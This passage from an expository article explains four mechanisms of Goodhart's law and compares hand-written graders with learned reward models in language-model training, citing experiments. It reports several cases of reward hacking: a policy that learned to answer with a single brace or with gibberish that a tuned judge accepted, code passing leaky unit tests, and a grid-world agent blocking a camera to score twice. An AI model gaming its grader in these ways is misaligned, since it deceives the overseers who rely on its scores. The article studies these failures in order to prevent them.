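# Four Mechanisms of Goodhart's Law in Fixed Metrics and Learned Reward Models

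## The four mechanisms and the two kinds of grader

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. If a school pays its teachers by test scores, the scores rise, but at some point higher scores no longer mean better-educated children. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, of British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later and better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

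Training an AI system means optimising a measure. A company that wants a language model to give correct and helpful answers cannot measure correctness or helpfulness directly, so it builds something that scores each answer and trains the model to raise the score. The goal, or true reward, is what the designer wants. The proxy is the score, the grader is what produces it, and the policy is the model being trained. Some graders are rules written by people. Others are neural networks that learned to score from examples, and researchers disagree about whether these fail in ways that written rules do not. The disagreement is hard to follow if one treats Goodhart's law as a single phenomenon.

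Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2017 that proxies break under optimisation through at least four mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. David Manheim then helped him write the scheme up as a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2018). Manheim and Garrabrant define each mechanism, give a small model of it, and split some of the mechanisms further. They concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart himself was discussing.

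In their formal set-up, a single actor, the regulator, faces a system that can be in many states. Each state s has a true value G(s), which the regulator cares about but cannot observe, and a proxy value M(s), which the regulator can observe. The regulator picks a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) is at least c. The regulator optimises harder by raising c. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse.

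Garrabrant illustrated the four mechanisms with basketball. A scout wants good players but cannot see ability directly, and knows that tall people tend to be better at the game. Ability is G, height is M, and c is the minimum height for a place on the team.

### What selection alone can do

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise, or M = G + noise. A state with a very high M probably has both a high G and high noise, so selecting on M partly selects for noise. Suppose the goal and noise are independent and follow bell curves, and the goal has three times the variance of the noise. Then a state that scores 4 units above average on the proxy is, on average, 3 units above average on the goal. The scout sees the same effect when a seven-footer picked off the street turns out to be decent at basketball but nowhere near professional standard. When Garrabrant was writing,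 the best player in the league was 6 feet 3 inches tall.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) identifies this with the optimiser's curse in statistics. An estimate that is unbiased across all candidates can still be too high for the top one, because that candidate was selected for its high estimate. Where possible, the remedy is a Bayes estimate, which shrinks the original estimate in advance by the amount that noise is likely to have contributed. This usually corrects the overestimate without improving the choice, but sometimes it improves the choice too. In the paper's example, the goal has variance 1 and the proxy equals the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. A reading of 10.3 then almost certainly means a true value of 0.3, and a reading of −9.5 a true value of 0.5, so someone who knows how the noise works will prefer the option with the much lower reading. However, Bayes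 estimates are often impossible to compute in the cases people care about, and they are trustworthy only if their assumptions include something close to the truth.

Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid. It is hard to avoid because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same thing; Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of measure escapes it. It is benign because, if this is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, even though it will be worse than it looks. Majka and El-Mhamdi show this for normally distributed noise. As the threshold c rises, the average goal value among the surviving states keeps rising in proportion to c, even though the correlation between M and G among those states falls towards zero. Similarly, in a basketball squad where everyone is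 over seven feet tall, height is a poor guide to who plays better, but the squad is still better than one picked at random.

Whether the effect is benign depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when the noise is normally distributed. It also finds that M and G can be negatively correlated among the top scorers when the noise has a thicker tail than the goal (enormous errors are rare, but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) draws a similar line between thin-tailed and thick-tailed error in the reward used to train language models.

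Extremal Goodhart concerns states unlike any the regulator had seen when choosing the proxy. The correlation between M and G was real, but the regulator observed it in ordinary conditions, and a very high M may occur only in extraordinary ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. A scout who keeps raising the height threshold eventually picks Wadlow, and could not have predicted how badly that pick would turn out by allowing for any amount of ordinary noise.

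Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways for this to happen. In model insufficiency, one relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned too crude a version of it. Suppose the goal is x − x²/100 for some feature x, and the regulator has observed only values of x up to 5. The squared term subtracts at most 0.25 over that range, so a straight line fits the data well and "more x is better" looks like a sound rule. A regulator who follows that rule passes the best point at x = 50 and reaches x = 100, where the goal is back to zero. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs from one region to another. The goal equals M plus one term while M is below some point, and M plus a different term above it. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately up to the speed it was designed for and consistently too low beyond that. Perfect knowledge of the ordinary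 region would protect a regulator only against model insufficiency.

Garrabrant also offered a geometrical illustration of why extremal Goodhart can look like success for a long time. In it, a proxy and a goal are positively correlated, and every possible case lies inside a disc, with the proxy on one axis, the goal on the other and the average case at the centre. If we draw ten cases and keep the one with the highest proxy, its goal value will probably be good. If we draw a hundred, it will probably be better. But if we draw enough, the case we keep will be at the edge of the disc, where the proxy reaches its maximum. The goal is only average there, because the limits on what is possible determine its value instead of the correlation.

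Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They find the extremal kind especially worrying because the proxy can fail suddenly, with little or no warning. Tests under weak optimisation don't reveal this failure because they never reach the region where it occurs. In practice, some regressional error is always present, and an extremal failure adds to it.

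### Intervention, and agents with other goals

So far the regulator has only selected states, by looking over those that exist or would have occurred anyway and keeping the ones with high scores. A regulator can also intervene, which means acting to make the score high.

Causal Goodhart arises when a correlation between proxy and goal is real but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, a coach who notices that tall teams win might give his players high-heeled shoes. The shoes would increase the team's measured height, but they would also slow the players down and cause more foot injuries. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

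Manheim and Garrabrant describe three points at which the intervention can enter.

- It can act on a shared cause. Two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills every pupil in test-taking, scores on both may rise, but the shared skill no longer separates one pupil from another, and a high score on one test now carries less information about the other. The outcome need not be worse than before; further drilling just buys less and less.
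- It can act on an intermediary, some X that lies on the path by which the goal influences the metric. Once the regulator sets X by hand, the metric moves with X and the goal no longer has any influence on it.
- It can act on the metric itself, as when a teacher simply alters the grades. The coach with the shoes belongs here.

This can happen even when the original model is accurate. An engineer may use an excellent model of wind speeds to choose a site, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind and change the relationship the model described.

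Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart follows from the definition, since the problem disappears if one samples a state with a high proxy value rather than causing the value to be high. A scout who selects tall players therefore cannot make the coach's mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant add that a regulator who has the causal structure wrong, but only ever selects, will suffer worse regressional or extremal effects and no causal ones. For example, a scout might believe that height produces skill when both come from a third factor. Selecting on height would then work less well than he expects, but he would still only be choosing among existing people.

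Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent, with a goal that differs from the regulator's. Young players who know that scouts want height overstate their height. Garrabrant took this to be the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark, and it is also the closest of the four to Campbell's law, which holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator. (Manheim and Garrabrant think that Campbell may have the better claim to priority.)

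An agent can exploit a regulator's selection without falsifying anything. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus a factor X that averages zero. The agent then chooses its own metric, which is its own goal multiplied by X. Over all states, the agent's metric and goal are uncorrelated. But a regulator who selects for high scores also selects for high X, by the regressional effect, and within the selected states the agent's metric and goal rise together.

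In the other family of cases, the regulator gives the agent a motive. This is called the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. The regulator adds its metric to the agent's existing goal, and the agent looks for the easiest way to raise the metric. Often the easiest way is to change another cause of the metric that never varied while the regulator was watching, such as the number of snakes in captivity. The agent, rather than the regulator, then produces a causal failure. It can also produce a regressional or extremal failure by searching harder than the regulator would have. An AI model in training looks like the limiting case, an agent whose only incentive is the metric, though people dispute whether something with no prior goal counts as an adversary.

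The four mechanisms often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat adversaries as working through the other three. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, roughly speaking, the regressional mechanism still tends to set in first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by the causal, the extremal and finally the adversarial. If this is right, a designer who has dealt with the failures visible at one level of optimisation has learned little about the failures at the next.

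### Two ways to mark a mathematics answer

The two kinds of grader are easiest to compare when they do the same job, such as grading a mathematics question with a known reference answer. The policy writes a solution that ends in an answer, and the grader decides whether that answer agrees with the reference.

A fixed metric is a grader that someone wrote by hand as a rule or program. For mathematics, it is an answer-matching program, which Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, call a rule-based verifier. It consists of many hand-written rules about which expressions are equivalent. It may have a rule that 0.5 equals 1/2 but none that an angle of 0.5π equals 90°. It may also mark "180 minutes" wrong because the reference answer is "3 hours". These errors are false negatives, in which the grader rejects a correct output. In a false positive, it accepts a wrong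 one. For code, a familiar fixed metric is the unit test, which runs a piece of code and checks the result against an expected value.

A learned grader is one whose verdict comes from a trained network. For the mathematics question, it is a language model acting as judge, which compares the policy's answer with the reference answer and sometimes also sees the question. Developers don't have to anticipate that minutes convert into hours, because the judge learned this from its training text. Huang and colleagues distinguish judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict from those that output the verdict directly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes judges trained specially to compare answers from general-purpose models prompted to do so, and tests 13 judges of both sorts and a matching program called math-verify on the same 168 cases. Huang and colleagues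 also built a hybrid of the two kinds of grader, in which the program marks first and the judge rechecks only the answers that the program rejected.

The program separates right from wrong answers using rules that a person can read and amend one at a time, while the judge uses millions or billions of numerical weights that training fitted to examples. Either grader may mark a fixed set of answers accurately and still become unreliable while a policy trains against it.

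Plenty of tasks have no reference answer. A user who writes that they are panicking about tomorrow's presentation could get a blunt reply or a warm one, and no program can mark which is better. The standard response is to ask people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book that he has kept revising into 2026, sets out how developers turn such judgments into a grader. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model and replace its word-predicting output with a small component that yields a single number, the score r. They train it on the assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, that the chance of people preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the scores:

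P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2, its chance is about 88%. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made, so the loss is about 0.13 when the preferred reply leads by 2 and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, which tends to raise the scores of preferred replies relative to those of rejected ones. The resulting reward model is a learned grader, trained on comparisons to predict which output people prefer.

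Two features of the recipe matter for Goodhart's law. First, the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and no particular score marks a reply as good enough. Second, the reward model returns a score for any text, even though it is trained on a finite set of pairs written by whatever models or people were available. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for this stage.

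Developers can also train learned graders on other kinds of labels. An outcome reward model is trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, and a process reward model is trained on judgments of each step in a chain of reasoning. Developers can also use more than one kind of grader in the same project. According to Lambert, one stage of training for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used roughly a million preference pairs, and the next used reinforcement learning on about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. The final stage of the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, uses both checkable answers and reward models.

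### How training pushes on a grader

Reinforcement learning for language models is a loop. The policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The slightly changed policy then produces the next batch. Late in training, the grader is therefore scoring outputs from a different policy than at the start, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this shift among the central concerns of training against a learned reward. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score is still rising but the true reward has begun to fall. Experimenters have produced this pattern with reward models.

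Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise and involves no training. It draws n outputs from a policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The number n plays the same role as the regulator's threshold c. If no two outputs tie, the best of 99 scores higher, on average, than 99 per cent of what the policy would ordinarily produce.

To compare how hard methods like these have optimised, researchers usually use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the one it started from. For an output drawn from the optimised policy, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over many such outputs. It is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. If a regulator keeps only the top 1 per cent of states and leaves their relative odds alone, each becomes 100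 times as probable as before, so the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

Researchers have long used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence between best-of-n and the original policy. It gives 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n adds a little over 2 nats. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, not the exact value earlier papers had claimed. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With many draws, the better output almost always wins, but its probability can at most double, from a half to one. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when n is not too large and every output is improbable,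 as is generally true of long passages of text.

KL divergence is also used to limit how far training moves the policy. In the common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, training maximises the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where the developer chooses β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting policy. Beirami and colleagues restate a known result that the optimal policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 0.1, one extra point of score makes an output about 22,000 times more likely relative to other outputs, even if the grader awarded the point by mistake.

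In Garrabrant's terms, best-of-n is selection. It can only return outputs that the original policy might have written anyway, so by his test it should be free of causal Goodhart. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The formula for its ideal result suggests that it is a softer form of selection, since it only reweights outputs that the starting policy could already produce. But the actual updates change the network's weights, and strengthening a feature in one high-scoring answer tends to strengthen it in answers to other questions, whether or not it helped there. That looks more like intervention than selection. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, because most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem.

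## The case that fixed metrics leave a policy little to exploit

Training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so wrongly accepted answers are more exploitable than wrongly rejected ones. An answer-matching program accepts an answer only if its rules can convert that answer into the reference, so a policy gains nothing from flattery or a confident tone. Nearly all of the program's mistakes are rejections of correct answers, which withhold reward but don't reinforce wrong answers. A language model acting as judge may make fewer mistakes in total, but more of them are acceptances, and a policy can learn to produce the outputs that trigger them. People who hold this view conclude that developers should use rules wherever rules can check the answer.

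### Why false positives are worse than false negatives

Suppose that the goal is a correct final answer, that the true reward and the proxy score are each either 1 or 0, and that the grader has no false positives. Then no output has a proxy score above its true reward, so a policy's average proxy score cannot exceed its average true reward, however long training runs. If training raises the average proxy score to 0.9, at least 90 per cent of the policy's answers are correct. The true reward can still fall a little during training. For example, a policy might start with 95 per cent correct answers, half of them in formats that the grader cannot read, and end with 90 per cent correct answers, all in formats that it can.

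This guarantee covers even outputs that the program's author never imagined. Extremal and adversarial Goodhart do their damage when such outputs score well despite being bad. A good answer-matching program gives a strange output no credit because it doesn't match. A judge doesn't reject strange outputs by default, because its network returns some verdict on any text, and nobody can list in advance the texts it will accept.

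Real programs have some false positives, though few. The average proxy score can exceed the true reward by at most the share of outputs that are false positives, so a fixed metric leaves the policy little to exploit only if that share stays small as the policy changes.

The usual training algorithm adds to the asymmetry. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which treats the policy's answers to a question as a group and pushes each one up or down in proportion to its advantage:

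advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and the grader rejects them all, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the grader wrongly accepts one, that answer has an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16, and each of the others has −0.26. False positives therefore get the most reinforcement on questions that the policy cannot yet answer.

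Now suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the grader wrongly rejects one of them. The three accepted answers have an advantage of 2.08 each, and the rejected one has −0.48, the same as the wrong answers. The false negative therefore pushes the policy slightly away from one correct answer, but the update as a whole still favours correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, cites experiments on code in which false positives did more harm than false negatives, even when both occurred at random and left the reward equally informative.

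### The reasons developers give

The best-known statement of this view is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, on two hand-written rewards of equal weight. The first rewarded accuracy. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a specified place, where a program could compare it with the reference answer, and its code had to pass a set of test cases. The second rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek-AI says it used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored whole answers or single steps, because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. With these two rewards alone, the model's accuracy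 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

DeepSeek-AI used reward models for helpfulness and safety, where it had no answer key, but it limited their use. The last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps, and the company added preference rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover the model, gives another reason for the late start: preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. This is good evidence of what experienced developers believe, but weaker evidence about the graders themselves, because the reward models and the rules graded different tasks.

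Other researchers make the point more strongly. Gupta and Joshi report that Cui and colleagues (2025) call exact match unhackable in their paper on PRIME, a method that trains on learned scores for individual reasoning steps. They also cite that paper for the finding that a process reward model loses accuracy during reinforcement learning if nobody updates it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) states that "in mathematics and code the verifier is exact", and treats a language-model judge as one of seven ways to degrade an exact grader.

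Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) make the strongest claim in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, writing that rewards from programs effectively eliminate the risk of reward hacking because a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker". They argue that a learned grader's score is the true score plus an error that varies from output to output, so training a policy to maximise the score moves it towards outputs where the error is large and positive. They call this "Adversarial Goodharting" and conclude that a sufficiently capable policy will eventually break any learned grader that stays fixed.

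However, that argument applies to any grader, neural network or not, whose error is large and positive somewhere the policy can reach. Srivastava and Aggarwal themselves warn a page later that if a set of unit tests is not exhaustive, the policy will "aggressively exploit coverage gaps". A compiler does not check that a program does what the user wanted, and a handful of test cases checks this only for those cases. The claim that rules eliminate reward hacking is therefore much more plausible for a final answer in mathematics, where the reference determines whether the answer is correct, than for code. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) takes the more careful position that deterministic rewards remove the ambiguity and bias of human preferences but that models can still exploit loopholes in the check.

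### Rules and judges on the same mathematics questions

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of grader on a fixed set of answers and then trained policies against the graders, which is the comparison this view requires.

For the fixed set, they took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected 8,000 answers from language models of different strengths. GPT-4o labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked a further sample of 1,000 labels and agreed very closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

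Huang and colleagues then ran three widely used answer-matching programs on the strongest model's answers. They report precision above 99 per cent for all three, meaning that fewer than 1 in 100 accepted answers was wrong. Recall, the share of correct answers that a program accepts, was lower. They report an average of 86 per cent, but that figure matches the simplest program, which mostly compares strings. The other two, which can parse mathematical notation, averaged 92 and 93 per cent. On the hardest dataset, the simplest program accepted only 78 per cent of correct answers. One program rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the reference answer used the standard symbol for the same quantity, the number of ways to choose 4 things from n.

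The policy in the training runs was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One run used only the best of the three programs, and the others used the hybrid of program and judge. Since the judge can only overturn rejections, each change it makes either corrects a false negative or adds a false positive.

The first judge was a small general-purpose reasoning model with no fine-tuning for marking. On the dataset used for training, adding it to the program raised recall from 93.5 to 96.8 per cent and lowered precision from 99.5 to 98.6 per cent. Huang and colleagues made the second judge by fine-tuning the same model on about 20,000 examples of its own marking that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the answers that the program had rejected, which are the only ones a hybrid's judge sees, fine-tuning raised average recall from 49 to 62 per cent and average precision from 68 to 73 per cent.

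The table gives the best result from each run. For the two mathematics datasets, this is the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, and for the science dataset, it is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. General-verifier is a judge that other researchers had fine-tuned to mark answers.

| Training data | Before training | Program alone | Program and untuned judge | Program and Huang's tuned judge | Program and general-verifier |
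|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | – | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | – | 35.9 | 45.0 |

To find out why the tuned judge did badly, Huang and colleagues computed an oracle reward, a more trusted score that the policy does not train on. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o mark the policy's answers. With the program alone, or the program and the untuned judge, the training reward and the oracle reward stayed close. With the tuned judge, the two diverged at about step 450 of the DeepscaleR run. The training reward rose sharply, the oracle reward later fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish,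 and the judge marked these answers correct.

The 55.6 in the table comes from the best checkpoint of a run that later collapsed. On DeepscaleR, a developer who stopped in time would have lost nothing by using the tuned judge instead of the program alone, but one who watched only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop. On the other two datasets, even the best checkpoint was worse than the program's. The rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions, where the best checkpoint was also slightly worse than the untrained model.

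This strongly supports the claim that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not predict how it will behave in training. It is weaker support for the claim that rules beat judges, because Huang and colleagues trained against four judges on DeepscaleR and the policy hacked only one. In every row of the table, the best result came from a program combined with a judge.

The fourth judge, xVerify, outputs a verdict directly, a type Huang and colleagues call discriminative. When it was combined with the program in a hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. The policy's final AIME score was 21.7 per cent, against 15.3 for the program alone and 20.4 for the program with the untuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A discriminative judge has no written reasoning for a policy to steer, and training only on right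 and wrong verdicts may also teach a judge to ignore irrelevant features of the text. They recommend rules where both precision and recall are high, hybrids elsewhere, and discriminative judges over judges that reason in text.

A defender of rules can reply that nobody could have identified the bad judge beforehand from its accuracy. It is also unclear whether the untuned judge was safe. When Huang and colleagues tried simple tricks on it directly, many of them worked, and the researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to find those tricks in training. If they are right, the 57.3 reflects the limits of a 7-billion-parameter policy, and training a stronger one against the same judge might end in another collapse. An answer-matching program has bugs too, but people can read its rules and work out which wrong answers it would accept.

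### What the rejections cost

In the same experiments, the program's caution lowered scores. Models trained with it scored 2.3 points lower on DeepscaleR than those trained with the hybrid that used the untuned judge, and 3.6 points lower on the science questions than those trained with the hybrid that used general-verifier. Training longer with the program did not close the gap on DeepscaleR. Training with the program also made poor use of the data. It produced a score of 55.0, only slightly above the 53.2 of an earlier model that started from the same base and trained on a tenth as many questions, and easier ones. The untuned judge added about a quarter to the training time.

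The programs seem to reject a larger share of correct answers as policies improve. The best of the three accepted 92 per cent of the correct answers from the two models that reason at length before answering, a smaller share than it accepted from the weaker models. Huang and colleagues think this is because the strongest models solve complex questions that the others cannot, and the answers to those questions are harder to match by rule. On science questions, where answers are more varied, the three programs accepted between 35 and 58 per cent of correct answers.

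Gupta and Joshi collected similar findings from elsewhere. In one audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, 38.5 per cent were correct, and the checker had usually rejected these because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Another audit tested four configurations of common checkers on rewrites of reference answers that were certain to be mathematically equivalent to the originals. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8 per cent of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2 per cent. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of them. So people who report training "with rules" may have used very different graders.

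These errors affect training. In a study of TinyV, a small model that rechecks a program's rejections, the policy reached 51.82 with the program's natural false negatives and 54.46 when those were corrected. The loss is larger when a checker rejects a whole category of answers, because the policy then gets no reward in that category and stops improving. Policies also adapt to the form of answer a checker accepts. In one experiment, the checker rejected answers in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. Another policy learned to put its final answer in the box that the checker requires. Such adaptations raise the proxy score without improving the mathematics, but they are mostly harmless because the answer in the box still has to be right.

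All these losses are a few points, and the training that produced them remained stable. Training with Huang's tuned judge scored 3.2 points lower on Skywork-OR1 and 5.5 lower on the science questions than training with the program alone, even at its best checkpoint. So this view is right that learned judges do more damage than fixed programs, at least when a policy manages to hack the judge. Adding TinyV can also reduce the program's losses, with a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for about 6 per cent more time per step. But TinyV is a learned grader too, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has reported how often it accepts wrong answers.

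### When a fixed metric does accept wrong work

Answer-matching programs have too few false positives to show much about what a policy does with the false positives of a fixed metric. Unit tests have many more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests on the same tasks from MBPP, a collection of short programming problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accept 15.3 per cent of the untrained model's programs that the extra tests reject.

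Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of these problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds. One group of runs earned reward for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analyses in advance.

On held-out problems, which Zhang always marked with the extra tests, the runs trained with stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead of those trained with the original tests, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Both groups improved on the untrained model. The gap was small even though the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. There was good reason to expect damage, because a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time, so the error does not average out as random noise would. The result held when Zhang repeated the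 experiment with two other small models from different developers.

The false positives were at their long-run level within the first few training steps and did not grow over 400 steps or in a continuation to 800. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang interprets this as training selecting errors the models already made, rather than teaching them to exploit the metric. Of the four mechanisms, this looks like regressional Goodhart, in which the score overstates how good the policy is but a higher score still comes with better work.

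The leaks had nothing in common, which is probably why the policy did not learn to exploit them. In the largest category of false positives, Zhang found that all 55 wrong programs were different, with no sign of a shared trick. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one problem is no help with the next problem, which has different tests. In a hybrid grader, by contrast, one network marks every answer, so an opening brace that gets a wrong answer accepted on one question may do the same on thousands. This seems to me the best argument for fixed metrics, but it covers only metrics whose flaws are each confined to one problem. It does not cover a policy that can overwrite the testing program, because that exploit works on every problem.

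Zhang's experiment did not include a learned grader, so it cannot show that one would have done worse. The inflation figure is also an imperfect measure of the original tests' errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the first model and found that only about 48 per cent were wrong programs. Many of the rest were labelled false positives because of faults in the extra tests.

### Exact and learned approval in a grid world

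In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced an exact grader with a learned one in a much simpler setting. Camera Dropbox is a game on a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent is supposed to score once while a camera watches, but the agent can also push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method meant to prevent such multi-step tricks. The agent plans only a step or so ahead, and an overseer with more foresight rewards each move based on how good it looks in the long run.

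In the original experiments, the approval came from an exact calculation. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5 per cent of games, while the agent trained using MONA with exact approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath replaced the exact calculation with two small classifiers. One predicted whether a move was part of intended behaviour, the other whether it was part of cheating, and the reward was the difference between their predictions. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of games.

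The fall from 99.9 to 11.9 is not a fair measure of how much learned grading hurts performance, because the original agents trained for about a million steps and Heath's trained for between 768 and 3,072, mostly with a single random seed. Heath attributes the result to too little training and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With longer training, the agent might have learned the intended behaviour, or it might have learned to exploit the classifiers.

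The 91.5 per cent is more informative because the reward in that condition was also a fixed metric, written by hand and computed exactly, and the agent exploited it in nearly every game. MONA changed both the reward and the planning horizon, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the grader. But it shows that an exactly computed reward can still be exploited if it rewards the wrong thing.

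### How far the evidence reaches

The main evidence for this view comes from tasks with short answers and a trusted key. Even there, the program measures the goal exactly only if the goal is a correct final answer. Srivastava and Aggarwal point out that a reward for the final answer is the same for a lucky guess as for a rigorous proof. If the developer wants valid reasoning, every correct answer reached by invalid reasoning is a false positive, so the guarantee for graders without false positives no longer applies.

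The policies were also small, with 7 billion parameters in Huang's experiments and 1 to 1.5 billion in Zhang's. Size matters because a policy has to be able to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. DeepSeek-AI worked at a far larger scale, but for reasoning tasks it reports only an observation about reward models, without a matched run for comparison. Huang's policy and Zhang's main one are both Qwen models, which is typical of the field. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

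The oracle in Huang's experiments was also a language model. GPT-4o labelled the fixed set of answers, supplied the labels for the tuned judge and then served as the more trusted score. The gap of 0.004 for xVerify means only that xVerify's hybrid and GPT-4o gave nearly the same average score, and an answer that both wrongly accepted would not widen it. People had confirmed GPT-4o's marking on ordinary answers, which are much easier to mark than those written by a policy after hundreds of steps of training against a judge. The divergence at step 450 is more reliable evidence than the lack of one for xVerify, because no reasonable marker would accept an opening brace as the solution to a mathematics problem.

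## The case that learned reward models fail in additional ways

Nobody wrote a rule telling Huang and colleagues' tuned judge to count an opening brace as a correct answer. They fitted the judge to about 20,000 marked examples, which did not determine how it would treat a one-character answer. People who think that learned graders fail in additional ways regard this as typical. They accept that a fixed metric can fail because its author wrote down the wrong thing. A learned grader can fail for the same reason if its labellers preferred the wrong things, but it also has errors that come from the fitting. Its scores are estimates from a finite sample, and they get less reliable further from that sample. It also returns a score for every possible text, though nobody specified what most of those scores should be. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100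 tokens.

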